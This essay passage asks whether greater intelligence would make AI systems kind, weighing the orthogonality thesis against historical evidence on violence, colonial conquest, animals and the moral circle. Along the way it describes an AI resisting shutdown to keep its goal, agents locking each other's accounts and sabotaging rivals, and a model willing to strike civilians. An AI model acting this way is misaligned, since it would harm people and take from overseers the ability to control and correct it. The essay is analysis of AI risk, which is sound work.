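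*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the first claim and then talk as if they had proved the second. In an informal poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that even people who know the term disagree about its meaning. The essay also notes that Bostrom expected some relationship, since he thought an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build.

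Intelligence and kindness could also go together without one causing the other. Nearly all developers want systems that don't harm people. If they can build them, most highly capable systems will be kind, just as most large aircraft have good brakes. That would be very good news, but the kindness would depend on the developers' skill and wouldn't support premise 3.

### Aaronson and the moral value of education

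The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the first claim and rejects the second. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI, he grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals. He jokes that he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, which in statistics corresponds to a correlation of zero. An angle of 80 degrees corresponds to a correlation of 0.17, so a pretty large angle allows for a weak correlation between intelligence and good goals.

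Aaronson's main argument is about education. If knowledge had no effect on goals, schooling would make people better at getting what they want without ever improving what they want. We should then prefer anyone who doesn't share our values to stay ignorant. He agrees that we sometimes should, and that the world would be better if the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. On the whole, though, he thinks education has widened people's sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He concludes that intelligence and goals must be linked in practice.

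Aaronson also calls the Second World War a test of the thesis. He argues that the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre, while first-rate scientists such as Max Planck and David Hilbert despised Hitler's ideology. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions. The Allies had most of the great physicists and mathematicians, and he thinks they won partly because their better morals attracted smarter people.

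This is weak evidence. Aaronson lists famous names without counting how many scientists of each rank joined the Nazi Party. He says he would have expected a philosopher like Martin Heidegger, who was very influential, to become a Nazi, which makes the claim hard to refute. Germany also drove out its Jewish scientists whatever their values were, so the talent that tolerant countries gained from them doesn't show that intelligence makes people tolerant. Nor was working for the Allies always working for a tolerant country, since the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union.

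The argument from education is better, but it is about humans. They start with some sympathy that education can extend, while a machine might start with none.

### Railton's argument from learning

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason why a capable AI might have moral concerns from the start or develop them later. In a 2020 paper, which Dung discusses at length in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Railton suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. A child learning to read faces, for instance, finds out both what other people believe and what hurts them. If both kinds of learning rest on the same ability, engineers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Railton points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

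Railton thinks moral abilities would normally develop along with an agent's other abilities, but he doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. His view therefore challenges only the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. Psychopaths are an awkward example for him, because some are very good at reading other people and use that skill to cheat them.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

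Leonard Dung replies that Railton's argument is about moral understanding, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone else, and write excellent ethics papers, without any desire to act on those answers.

Other critics argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and would then see that making paperclips isn't worth a lifetime's work. Dung agrees that it could ask, but doubts that it would have any motive to change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to produce a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a million if it adopts our goals. It judges the change by its current goal, so it refuses. A mother might refuse a pill that would stop her caring about her son, even if she were sure to be happier afterwards.

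The obvious objection is that people do change their deepest goals, sometimes because of an argument. One of Dung's two answers is that our final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This is hard to accept, because it implies that justice and the happiness of one's children are only means of getting food and air, yet hunger strikers risk death for justice.

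In his other answer, which is much more plausible, he concedes that intelligence and final goals might be linked in humans, but argues that they might not be in AI systems, which are very different from us. If so, premise 3 could be false even if Aaronson is completely right about schools and slavery.

Dung supports the second half of this claim with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The developers decide what earns reward, and he argues that they can train a system to excel at collecting almost any kind. For example, some systems that play video games have found ways to score points by moving in circles forever, and they do this with great skill without ever evaluating whether it is worthwhile.

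These game players are much narrower than a superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks whatever reward they used. If only some rewards produce that broad ability, the range of goals a very capable system could have would be limited too. A reward for circling would not teach a system to run a hospital, but a reward for running a profitable hospital might, and that goal could still conflict with the patients' interests.

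### Would moral truth motivate a machine?

A more ambitious argument, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, tries to close the gap between understanding and caring. It has four steps:

1. There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. (This is moral realism.)
2. We can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism.)
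4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

Many specialists accept the main premises. In a 2020 survey, 65 percent of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

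Many internalists also hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, or its moral motives might be too weak to outweigh its other goals.

Dung thinks the argument fails even if the strong form is true, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice but feel no urge to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges that he ought to do what he advises. Similarly, if a superintelligence declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, a strong internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement. Likewise, if you define a friend as someone who would never betray you, you have a reason to stop calling a traitor your friend, but the definition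 doesn't protect you from betrayal.

The argument therefore depends on two meanings of "know". If knowing a moral truth means being able to state and apply it, a superintelligence would probably know it, but internalism doesn't imply that it would care. If knowing also requires making a genuine moral judgement, internalism implies that a superintelligence that knew the truth would have a motive to act on it, but being intelligent wouldn't guarantee that it knew. A mind that made no genuine moral judgements could be just as good at engineering and war, though a defender may be right that this gap in its understanding would make it less than fully superintelligent.

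### Pinker on machines and the will to dominate

Pinker credits better reasoning with part of the historical decline in violence, but he does not expect intelligence by itself to give machines any particular goal. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He argues that natural selection is competitive and so gave humans the urge to defeat rivals and accumulate resources along with the ability to reason, and that engineers can build the reasoning without the urge.

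The argument that the desire for power comes from evolution rather than intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It weakens the hope that machines will be kind as much as the fear that they will seek power, since parental love, loyalty and guilt are also products of evolution.

Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an Alignment Forum discussion, object that Pinker overlooks instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Pinker's own example is an AI whose only goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. It doesn't want to dominate anyone, but if it expects the level to be right on 99 days out of 100 while it is running and on only 50 if it is switched off, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The Claude agents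 that locked each other's accounts to finish a programming task may be a small real example, since they were removing obstacles and didn't need to want power to do so.

An AI could want cooperation as a means too, like the students who cooperated in long games and defected in short ones. So Pinker's argument rules out the idea that intelligence must make an agent want power or kindness for its own sake, but it leaves open how often a machine would find either useful.

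Pinker also objects that the paperclip story assumes an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He thinks intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what people intend. This is in tension with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something, because an AI could understand that nobody wants the town below the dam to flood and flood it anyway. His reply works for a system whose goal is to carry out its makers' intentions, since better understanding then means better behaviour, but building such a system is the hard part. He also relies on engineers to test machines before giving them control, which helps only if a machine behaves the same way after the test.

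Some of Pinker's 2019 essay is out of date. He described AI systems as idiot savants that could do no abstract, step-by-step reasoning, which is plainly untrue of systems that prove famous theorems. The blogger Scott Alexander presses this point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), observing that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so it makes sense to call some models more intelligent than others. This weakens Pinker's argument that superhuman AI is a confused idea, but his claim about motives doesn't depend on that argument.

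### Why Pinker's signature shows little

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Pinker signed it, but his signature does not show that he has come to believe AI could seize power. The statement's first sentence mentions AI that might "concentrate power and escape human control", but this describes Anthropic's own warnings. The signatories object that the company races to build such AI anyway, has weakened its safety pledges and uses its reputation for safety to win investors and influence.

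Pinker is listed there as a signatory but gives no reasons of his own. Other signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, acknowledged that the signatories "disagree on almost everything".

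Pinker's other writing from the same autumn suggests he had not changed his mind. In September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", though he accepted that AI has real dangers. Five days after the statement appeared, he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which openly mocks a forecast of human extinction. He may have signed simply because he worries about what a powerful company could do with AI. That would fit his 2019 essay, which endorses the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine. But this is a guess, and his signature is not evidence of what intelligent machines will want.

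### Do models learn human motives from human writing?

Language models complicate Dung's contrast between humans and AI because they learn first from text that people wrote, and only later from rewards. To predict how a story continues, a model has to learn a lot about guilt, promises and revenge. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the possibility that an agent can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. If so, a model could acquire from human text the sense of social responsibility that humans got from evolution.

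But the same training rewards a model as much for predicting a murderer's confession as for predicting a nurse's diary. The model learns to imitate both writers' motives, which is a form of understanding, and Dung distinguishes understanding from caring. He also cites a philosopher who argues that systems trained only on examples can't have goals. If so, a model's goals would have to come from the later training. Aaronson is less sure that there is one right answer. He writes that ChatGPT's goal is to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next word, both, or neither, depending on how you describe it.

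The experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that learning from human writing only partly determines how cooperative a model is. All the models that Li and Shirado tested had learned from enormous amounts of it. Yet when they played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, DeepSeek's model hardly ever cooperated and the other three nearly always did. Reasoning in many steps also made GPT-4o much less generous, so whatever norm it had learned did not hold up well under reflection, although Claude's did.

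When Anthropic's agents came into conflict, they behaved like people, sabotaging their rivals and often apologizing later. But the older and newer models had all learned from human writing, so learning from it alone can't explain why the newer ones made peace more often.

Models may also pick up human prejudices. In Fitoussi's small test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ready to strike Chinese civilians but not American ones. American books and newspapers are one possible source of this difference, but later training could also have produced it.

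None of these studies varied the training text. A direct test would be to train two models in the same way, except with all stories and arguments about right and wrong removed from one model's training text, and then compare how they treat others when nobody can punish them. If they behaved alike, human writing would have less moral influence on models than optimists hope.

In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, discusses how human-like a safe AI's motives need to be, drawing on an essay about the same question. An AI with very strange interests and a firm refusal to hurt anyone could be safer than one with a full set of human motives, including ambition, tribal loyalty and the desire for revenge.

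## Would peace among powerful agents protect weaker ones?

In 2025 Scott Sumner debated Nate Soares at LessOnline, a gathering of online writers, about how ethical we should expect AI systems to be. Sumner thinks agents have become more ethical as they have become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that this will continue once AI systems are smarter than us. He defended this view at greater length in another debate there, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*, which predates today's AI, makes a similar argument. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary, it argues that people got better because they got smarter, so AI systems will become wiser and kinder than we are.

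Peter McCluskey replied on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that Sumner was making two claims. One is that the beings who dominate the future will cooperate with each other, partly because their ethics will be at least as advanced as ours. The other is that they will cooperate with humans. McCluskey puts the chance of cooperation among the dominant beings at 90 percent or more, and he worries mostly about whether it will include us. If there were a 50 percent chance that this cooperation would include us, the chance that both claims are true could be as low as 45 percent.

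Powerful agents could keep peace with each other without protecting weaker ones, because the incentives differ. Ten AI systems that can hurt each other all gain from a rule against doing so. If they extended the rule to humans, they would give up whatever they might have taken from us, and they might get nothing in return.

### Could an AI have better ethics than its makers?

Sumner uses the Nazis to illustrate his hope for unaligned AI. He argues that an AI that shared Nazi values would hate Jews, while one that no longer held those values would have more empathy for them. Our own culture is probably still making moral mistakes, so a wiser AI might correct those too.

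McCluskey thinks this is partly right but probably depends on contradictions within Nazi morality. An AI that was told to punish only the guilty, and then to kill children, could notice the conflict and drop the second order. If its makers consistently valued nobody but themselves, it would find no conflict to resolve. An AI could also stop hating a group without starting to care about it. For example, a machine that wanted only paperclips would not hate Jews, but it would have no reason to spare them.

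In his other reply, McCluskey takes Sumner's position to imply that psychopaths can't empathize because something is missing from their thinking. But according to the expert opinion he cites, they can empathize when it serves their goals or when someone prompts them to, and usually don't. He took that summary from an AI search engine, so it is weak evidence. If it is correct, psychopaths are an example of people who can understand others without caring about them.

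### Conquest by countries that were safe at home

Homicide in Western Europe had fallen a long way by the nineteenth century, yet European governments spent much of that century conquering people in Africa and Asia. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald, 2023) lists 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. It defines these as wars outside Europe that killed at least 1,000 people, fought by European states or other great powers against opponents they didn't recognize as states. An average of 9.3 colonial wars began each decade, compared with 5 wars between states. Colonial wars were most common in the late nineteenth century.

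MacDonald then compared how governments treated civilians in the two kinds of war. Mass killing here means intentionally killing at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years.

| | States that targeted civilians | States that carried out mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial wars, nineteenth century | 69% | 8% |
| Colonial wars, twentieth century | 87% | 21% |
| Wars between states, nineteenth century | 6% | 2% |
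| Wars between states, twentieth century | 38% | 7% |

In both centuries, governments were far more likely to target civilians in colonial wars. Colonial powers also became more likely to do so over time, even as their citizens became better educated. Better records of recent wars may explain some of that increase. An earlier study of 84 colonial wars found that only 29 percent of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald attributes his higher figure to a larger sample and to newer historical research, which has uncovered abuses in campaigns that scholars once cited as models of restraint.

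Nobody knows how many people died in colonial wars. MacDonald cites an estimate of 25 to 30 million for wars of colonial expansion alone, 95 percent of them civilians. Estimates for a single war can differ widely. Some sources put the excess deaths in Kenya's Mau Mau rebellion at 300,000, while a later demographic study put them at 30,000 to 60,000. Colonial governments exaggerated their enemies' battle losses and played down civilian deaths, so counts can be too high or too low.

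The standard long-run series of war deaths should include these wars, but it misses many of the deaths. Rutar's figures since 1400 draw on Peter Brecke's catalogue, which covers attacks by organized groups on civilians and tries to count deaths from hunger and disease. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) describes the catalogue as incomplete, especially for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Brecke thought it could grow by 20 percent or more. When he had no death estimate for a conflict, Our World in Data entered 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion. A campaign that killed 5,000 villagers but had no estimate would be recorded at less than 1 percent of its real toll.

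Data on war deaths may leave out many of the people killed in colonial expansion. If colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people over 150 years, in a world of about 1.2 billion, it killed an average of roughly 14 to 17 per 100,000 each year. Yet Rutar's series has a 15-year stretch in the late nineteenth century with only 1 war death per 100,000 a year. Either most of the colonial deaths fell in other years, or the estimate is much too high, or the series leaves out many of them. The databases of wars between states, which Clauset and others used to study the Long Peace, exclude colonial wars by definition.

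Several critics accuse Pinker of neglecting colonial violence. *Relative angels and absolute demons* quotes *The New Yorker*'s Elizabeth Kolbert, who called him "virtually silent" on colonialism. According to Lancaster's *Review of The Darker Angels of Our Nature*, the historian Caroline Elkins charges that he ignored or denied the British Empire's violence in the twentieth century. Pinker's own definition of violence covers the subject, since his *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* includes genocide and deliberate famines.

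But adding the missing deaths would make the nineteenth century look worse and the later fall look larger, because colonial wars nearly disappeared after the colonies became independent. The omission is a bigger problem for premise 4, that the peace would extend to humans. After 1945 the great powers avoided direct war with each other, but this peace did not protect weaker people, since MacDonald still finds eight cases of mass killing in colonial wars.

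### What happened to animals

Pinker (2011), in *A History of Violence*, lists the treatment of animals among the areas where violence has declined. This is true of some customs, such as burning cats for entertainment, but hard to defend for animals in general. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. That is between eight and nine for every person alive. Murder and war kill roughly 740,000 people a year, so people kill about 95,000 of these animals for every human they kill.

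Factory farming grew while intelligence test scores were rising, so better reasoning evidently didn't prevent it. McCluskey suggests comparing chickens with cats. Both are far less intelligent than we are, but people who pay a vet to treat a cat also eat chicken. He thinks most people know about the ethical problem with factory farms but respond mainly to cost. His impression is that greater human intelligence hasn't improved how we treat animals, while greater wealth has improved it slightly.

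Welfare reforms fit that impression. The European Union banned the barren battery cage for laying hens from 2012, while allowing larger cages with perches and nests. In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters backed a law requiring cage-free eggs. Both places are rich enough that slightly more expensive eggs are no great sacrifice. But people also buy more meat as they get richer, and MacAskill observes that meat consumption has risen vastly. So far the extra demand has affected far more animals than the reforms have.

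Being kept by someone kinder might not be pleasant either. McCluskey points out that parents now give children much less freedom to wander than they did when he was young, trading happiness for safety as a zoo does. He can easily imagine an AI treating adults that way.

### Has the moral circle grown?

People who expect AI systems to give weight to human interests often appeal to the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests an agent or society counts. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in *The Expanding Circle*, which opens with a passage by the historian W. E. H. Lecky. In the passage, concern begins with the family and spreads to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. If the circle grows as agents get smarter, a superintelligence might have the widest circle.

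In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies that people who tell this story leave out everyone who has been pushed outside the circle of moral concern. Ancient Greeks consulted their gods on matters of state and gave them property, food and slaves. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. Snakes and other sacred animals lost their protection when people stopped connecting them with gods. Gwern adds that we neglect our ancestors' graves, and that anyone who thinks a fetus is human must weigh millions of abortions a year against centuries of supposed progress.

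Gwern anticipates the obvious objection that gods don't exist, so nobody suffered when they lost their temples. Gwern answers with a remark C. S. Lewis made about witches, that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks he has no mice hasn't become humane. If we stopped executing witches only because we stopped believing in them, that wasn't moral progress, and defenders of the expanding circle can't count it as progress while dismissing the lost gods as a mere change of belief.

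I would not want to rest much on gods, and Gwern's case doesn't need them.

MacAskill counts the huge rise in imprisonment among the ways the world may have got worse. Gwern doubts that some apparent kindness is really kindness. For example, the United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, but no traitor could now help a foreign army occupy it. Gwern suspects the executions would resume if the country were in real danger. An AI that was merciful because humans couldn't threaten it might likewise stop being merciful once they could.

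The image of a moral circle also leaves out how much each member counts. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* notes that past societies usually gave women some moral standing, so much of women's progress came from counting for more within the circle. Other beings, such as swarms of insects or enemy soldiers, have had negative moral weight, meaning that people thought it good to destroy them. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* adds that groups can't all be ranked on a single scale of distance from us, and that caring more about one group may do little for another.

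A very wide moral circle could be bad for humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), argue that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI adopt principles that could lead us to rank human interests far below theirs, though the books play this down. Suppose an AI gives each of 8.2 billion humans ten times the weight it gives each of a trillion digital minds. If it divides resources in proportion to these weights, humans as a group get less than 8 percent.

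### Would moral progress continue?

McCluskey notes that we can check economic progress against fairly objective measures, such as life expectancy, but we judge the moral circle by our current standards. A trend towards those standards will look like progress to us even if it is a fad. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the same point in an essay, using Douglas Hofstadter's image of a beach at sunset, where everyone sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

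MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that attitudes to slavery, civil rights and women have improved, but doubt that whatever caused this would still work after AI systems surpass us. Liberal values may have spread by historical accident, because one group of countries industrialized first and won the major wars. Or they may have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade when human labour loses its value. A third possibility is that countries adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Similarly, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, when its president announced a revelation against it.

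People today may also agree less than they seem to. People with very different ideas of a good life all want to cure diseases, because health is useful for almost anything. With much more power, they could pursue what they want for its own sake, and their plans would diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

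Their most worrying point for premise 4 is that the workers, women and colonized peoples who won past struggles did so by arguing, marching and going on strike. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do any of that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. Humans could complain to an AI, but a strike would work only if the AI needed their labor.

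### Vallstrom's argument from wealth

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives a reason for hope that doesn't depend on moral insight. He regards morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation, and thinks AI systems that are subject to evolution in a broad sense would face the same pressure. His example is a hunter who has killed more than she can use. She loses little by giving some of the meat to an unlucky neighbour, but it may save his life, and he can feed her when her own luck runs out. This matters when luck varies a lot, as it did for Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who caught large game, on average, once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

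Extra resources have diminishing returns when each addition brings less benefit than the last. Vallstrom's stricter definition requires the benefit to eventually grow more slowly than every root of the amount (square root, cube root and so on). The logarithm meets this test, and he cites research in which people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income.

If an agent's benefit from *x* units of resources is ln *x*, then the more it has, the less it loses by giving one unit away. Suppose it gives one unit to someone who has only one. The recipient gains ln 2, or 0.69. A giver with 10 units loses 0.105, so it will give if it values the recipient's benefit at least 15 percent as much as its own. A giver with 1,000 units loses 0.001, so it needs to value the recipient's benefit only 0.14 percent as much. In the game between the two villages, by comparison, the weight *w* on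 the other's payoff had to exceed two thirds. A superintelligence with the resources of a solar system could help us even if it barely cared about us.

Vallstrom's evidence from human behaviour is mixed, as he acknowledges. In one experiment, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. Surveys suggest that people have become less racist and sexist as they have become richer. But some experiments find that people lie more readily when they stand to gain more. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has to accept, people give away a smaller share as the sum grows. That game is closer than the hunters' exchange to the position of humans facing a far stronger AI, because the recipient can't refuse, retaliate or repay.

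He also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if the galaxy has so many places where they could arise. Perhaps old civilizations and their AI systems gain so little from extra resources that they don't colonize whole galaxies. That would be encouraging, but we would also see no sign of other civilizations if none existed.

### Goals that always benefit from more

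The argument fails for an agent whose benefit keeps growing in proportion to its resources. If each unit of metal makes one more paperclip, the thousandth unit is worth as much to the agent as the first. The agent loses just as much by giving a unit away however rich it becomes, so to give us any, it would have to value our benefit as highly as its own.

Having some easily satisfied goals doesn't help much if an agent also has goals it can never fully satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider people who have both kinds. For example, suppose an agent's total benefit is 100 ln *x* + *y*, where *x* is what it spends on its own comfort and *y* is what it spends on a goal of the second kind. It spends its first 100 units on comfort, because up to that point each unit brings more benefit there, and the rest on the other goal. That goal gets half of the agent's resources if it has 200 units, and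 99.99 percent if it has a million. Growing wealth therefore makes the agent almost entirely devoted to that goal, whether it is helping others, making paperclips, or owning more galaxies than a rival.

Human billionaires are a discouraging example because they could give away nearly everything without noticing any change in their daily lives, but mostly don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, though, so gifts may still make up 20 to 50 percent of what they spend.

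Diminishing returns also can't make an agent care about us if it doesn't already. An agent that has 1,000 units and puts zero weight on our welfare still prefers 1,001, and will take our last unit if doing so lowers its utility by less than 0.001. Vallstrom himself expects old civilizations and super-AIs to help when helping takes little from them and another of their kind asks. He doesn't expect them to intervene everywhere, and says we probably wouldn't blame them for failing to help the Neanderthals.

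### When the strong have spared the weak

Conquerors have often spared people who were useful to them. Kings kept subjects alive to tax them, and colonial governments relied on local chiefs and soldiers. But MacDonald finds that colonial powers were more likely to target civilians where they depended on settlers or local intermediaries, who had rivals to eliminate and land to seize. Those who are kept alive because they are useful can also be treated badly, as chickens are. Humans may be useful to AI systems for a while, by running power stations and factories, but that protection would end once machines could do the work.

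McCluskey thinks people protect animals partly to show other people that they are cooperative. Dogs are good for this because they display gratitude that neighbours can see, while an octopus gives its protector little to show off. People's care for pets may therefore not be evidence that the strong will look after the weak for little in return. McCluskey sees no obvious reason for superintelligences to show each other that they are cooperative by caring for humans.

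Resistance can make conquest not worth the losses. France gave up Algeria in 1962 after nearly eight years of war. The war caused terrible suffering, and MacDonald finds that colonial powers were more likely to target civilians when their opponents fought as guerrillas. Humans could protect themselves this way only while they could still do an AI serious damage. The same ability gives a weak side its share in bargaining.

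Law can protect people who couldn't protect themselves. In Doom Debates' *AI Doom Debate* (2024), Kelvin Santos suggests that humans and AI systems will plausibly use compatible systems of money. He thinks AI systems would uphold a system that respects ownership even if their values came to differ from ours, so humans might keep a nontrivial share of capital. But such a system can exclude weaker people. Colonial settlers had secure titles to farms on land that their governments had taken from others. International law didn't cover the dispossessed, because the conquerors didn't recognize their societies as states, and excluding them didn't weaken the settlers' own contracts.

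The legal argument is stronger if humans and AI systems share one set of laws from the start. The weaker AI systems would then have a reason to defend our property, because a rule that let the strongest systems rob humans might let them rob weaker systems next. This depends on the AI systems being unequal and unsure of their future positions. If the AI systems could reliably tell humans from machines and trust each other to stop at humans, they could strip us of our rights without endangering their own.

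Sympathy is the only one of these protections that doesn't require the weak to have something to offer or threaten, and it has sometimes worked. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s and pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade. Enslaved people had rebelled and campaigned for their freedom, but many of their British supporters had nothing to gain. Yet British sympathy for enslaved people didn't stop British troops from massacring much of Delhi's population when they stormed the city in 1857.

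Sympathy in AI systems would have to come from their goals, and the orthogonality thesis implies that we shouldn't expect intelligence alone to produce it. McCluskey thinks uncertainty about the moral circle is enough to bring a sensible person's estimate of the chance of doom below 90 percent. He argues that we would have to look at which goals developers are likely to train into AI systems to bring it down to 50 percent or less.
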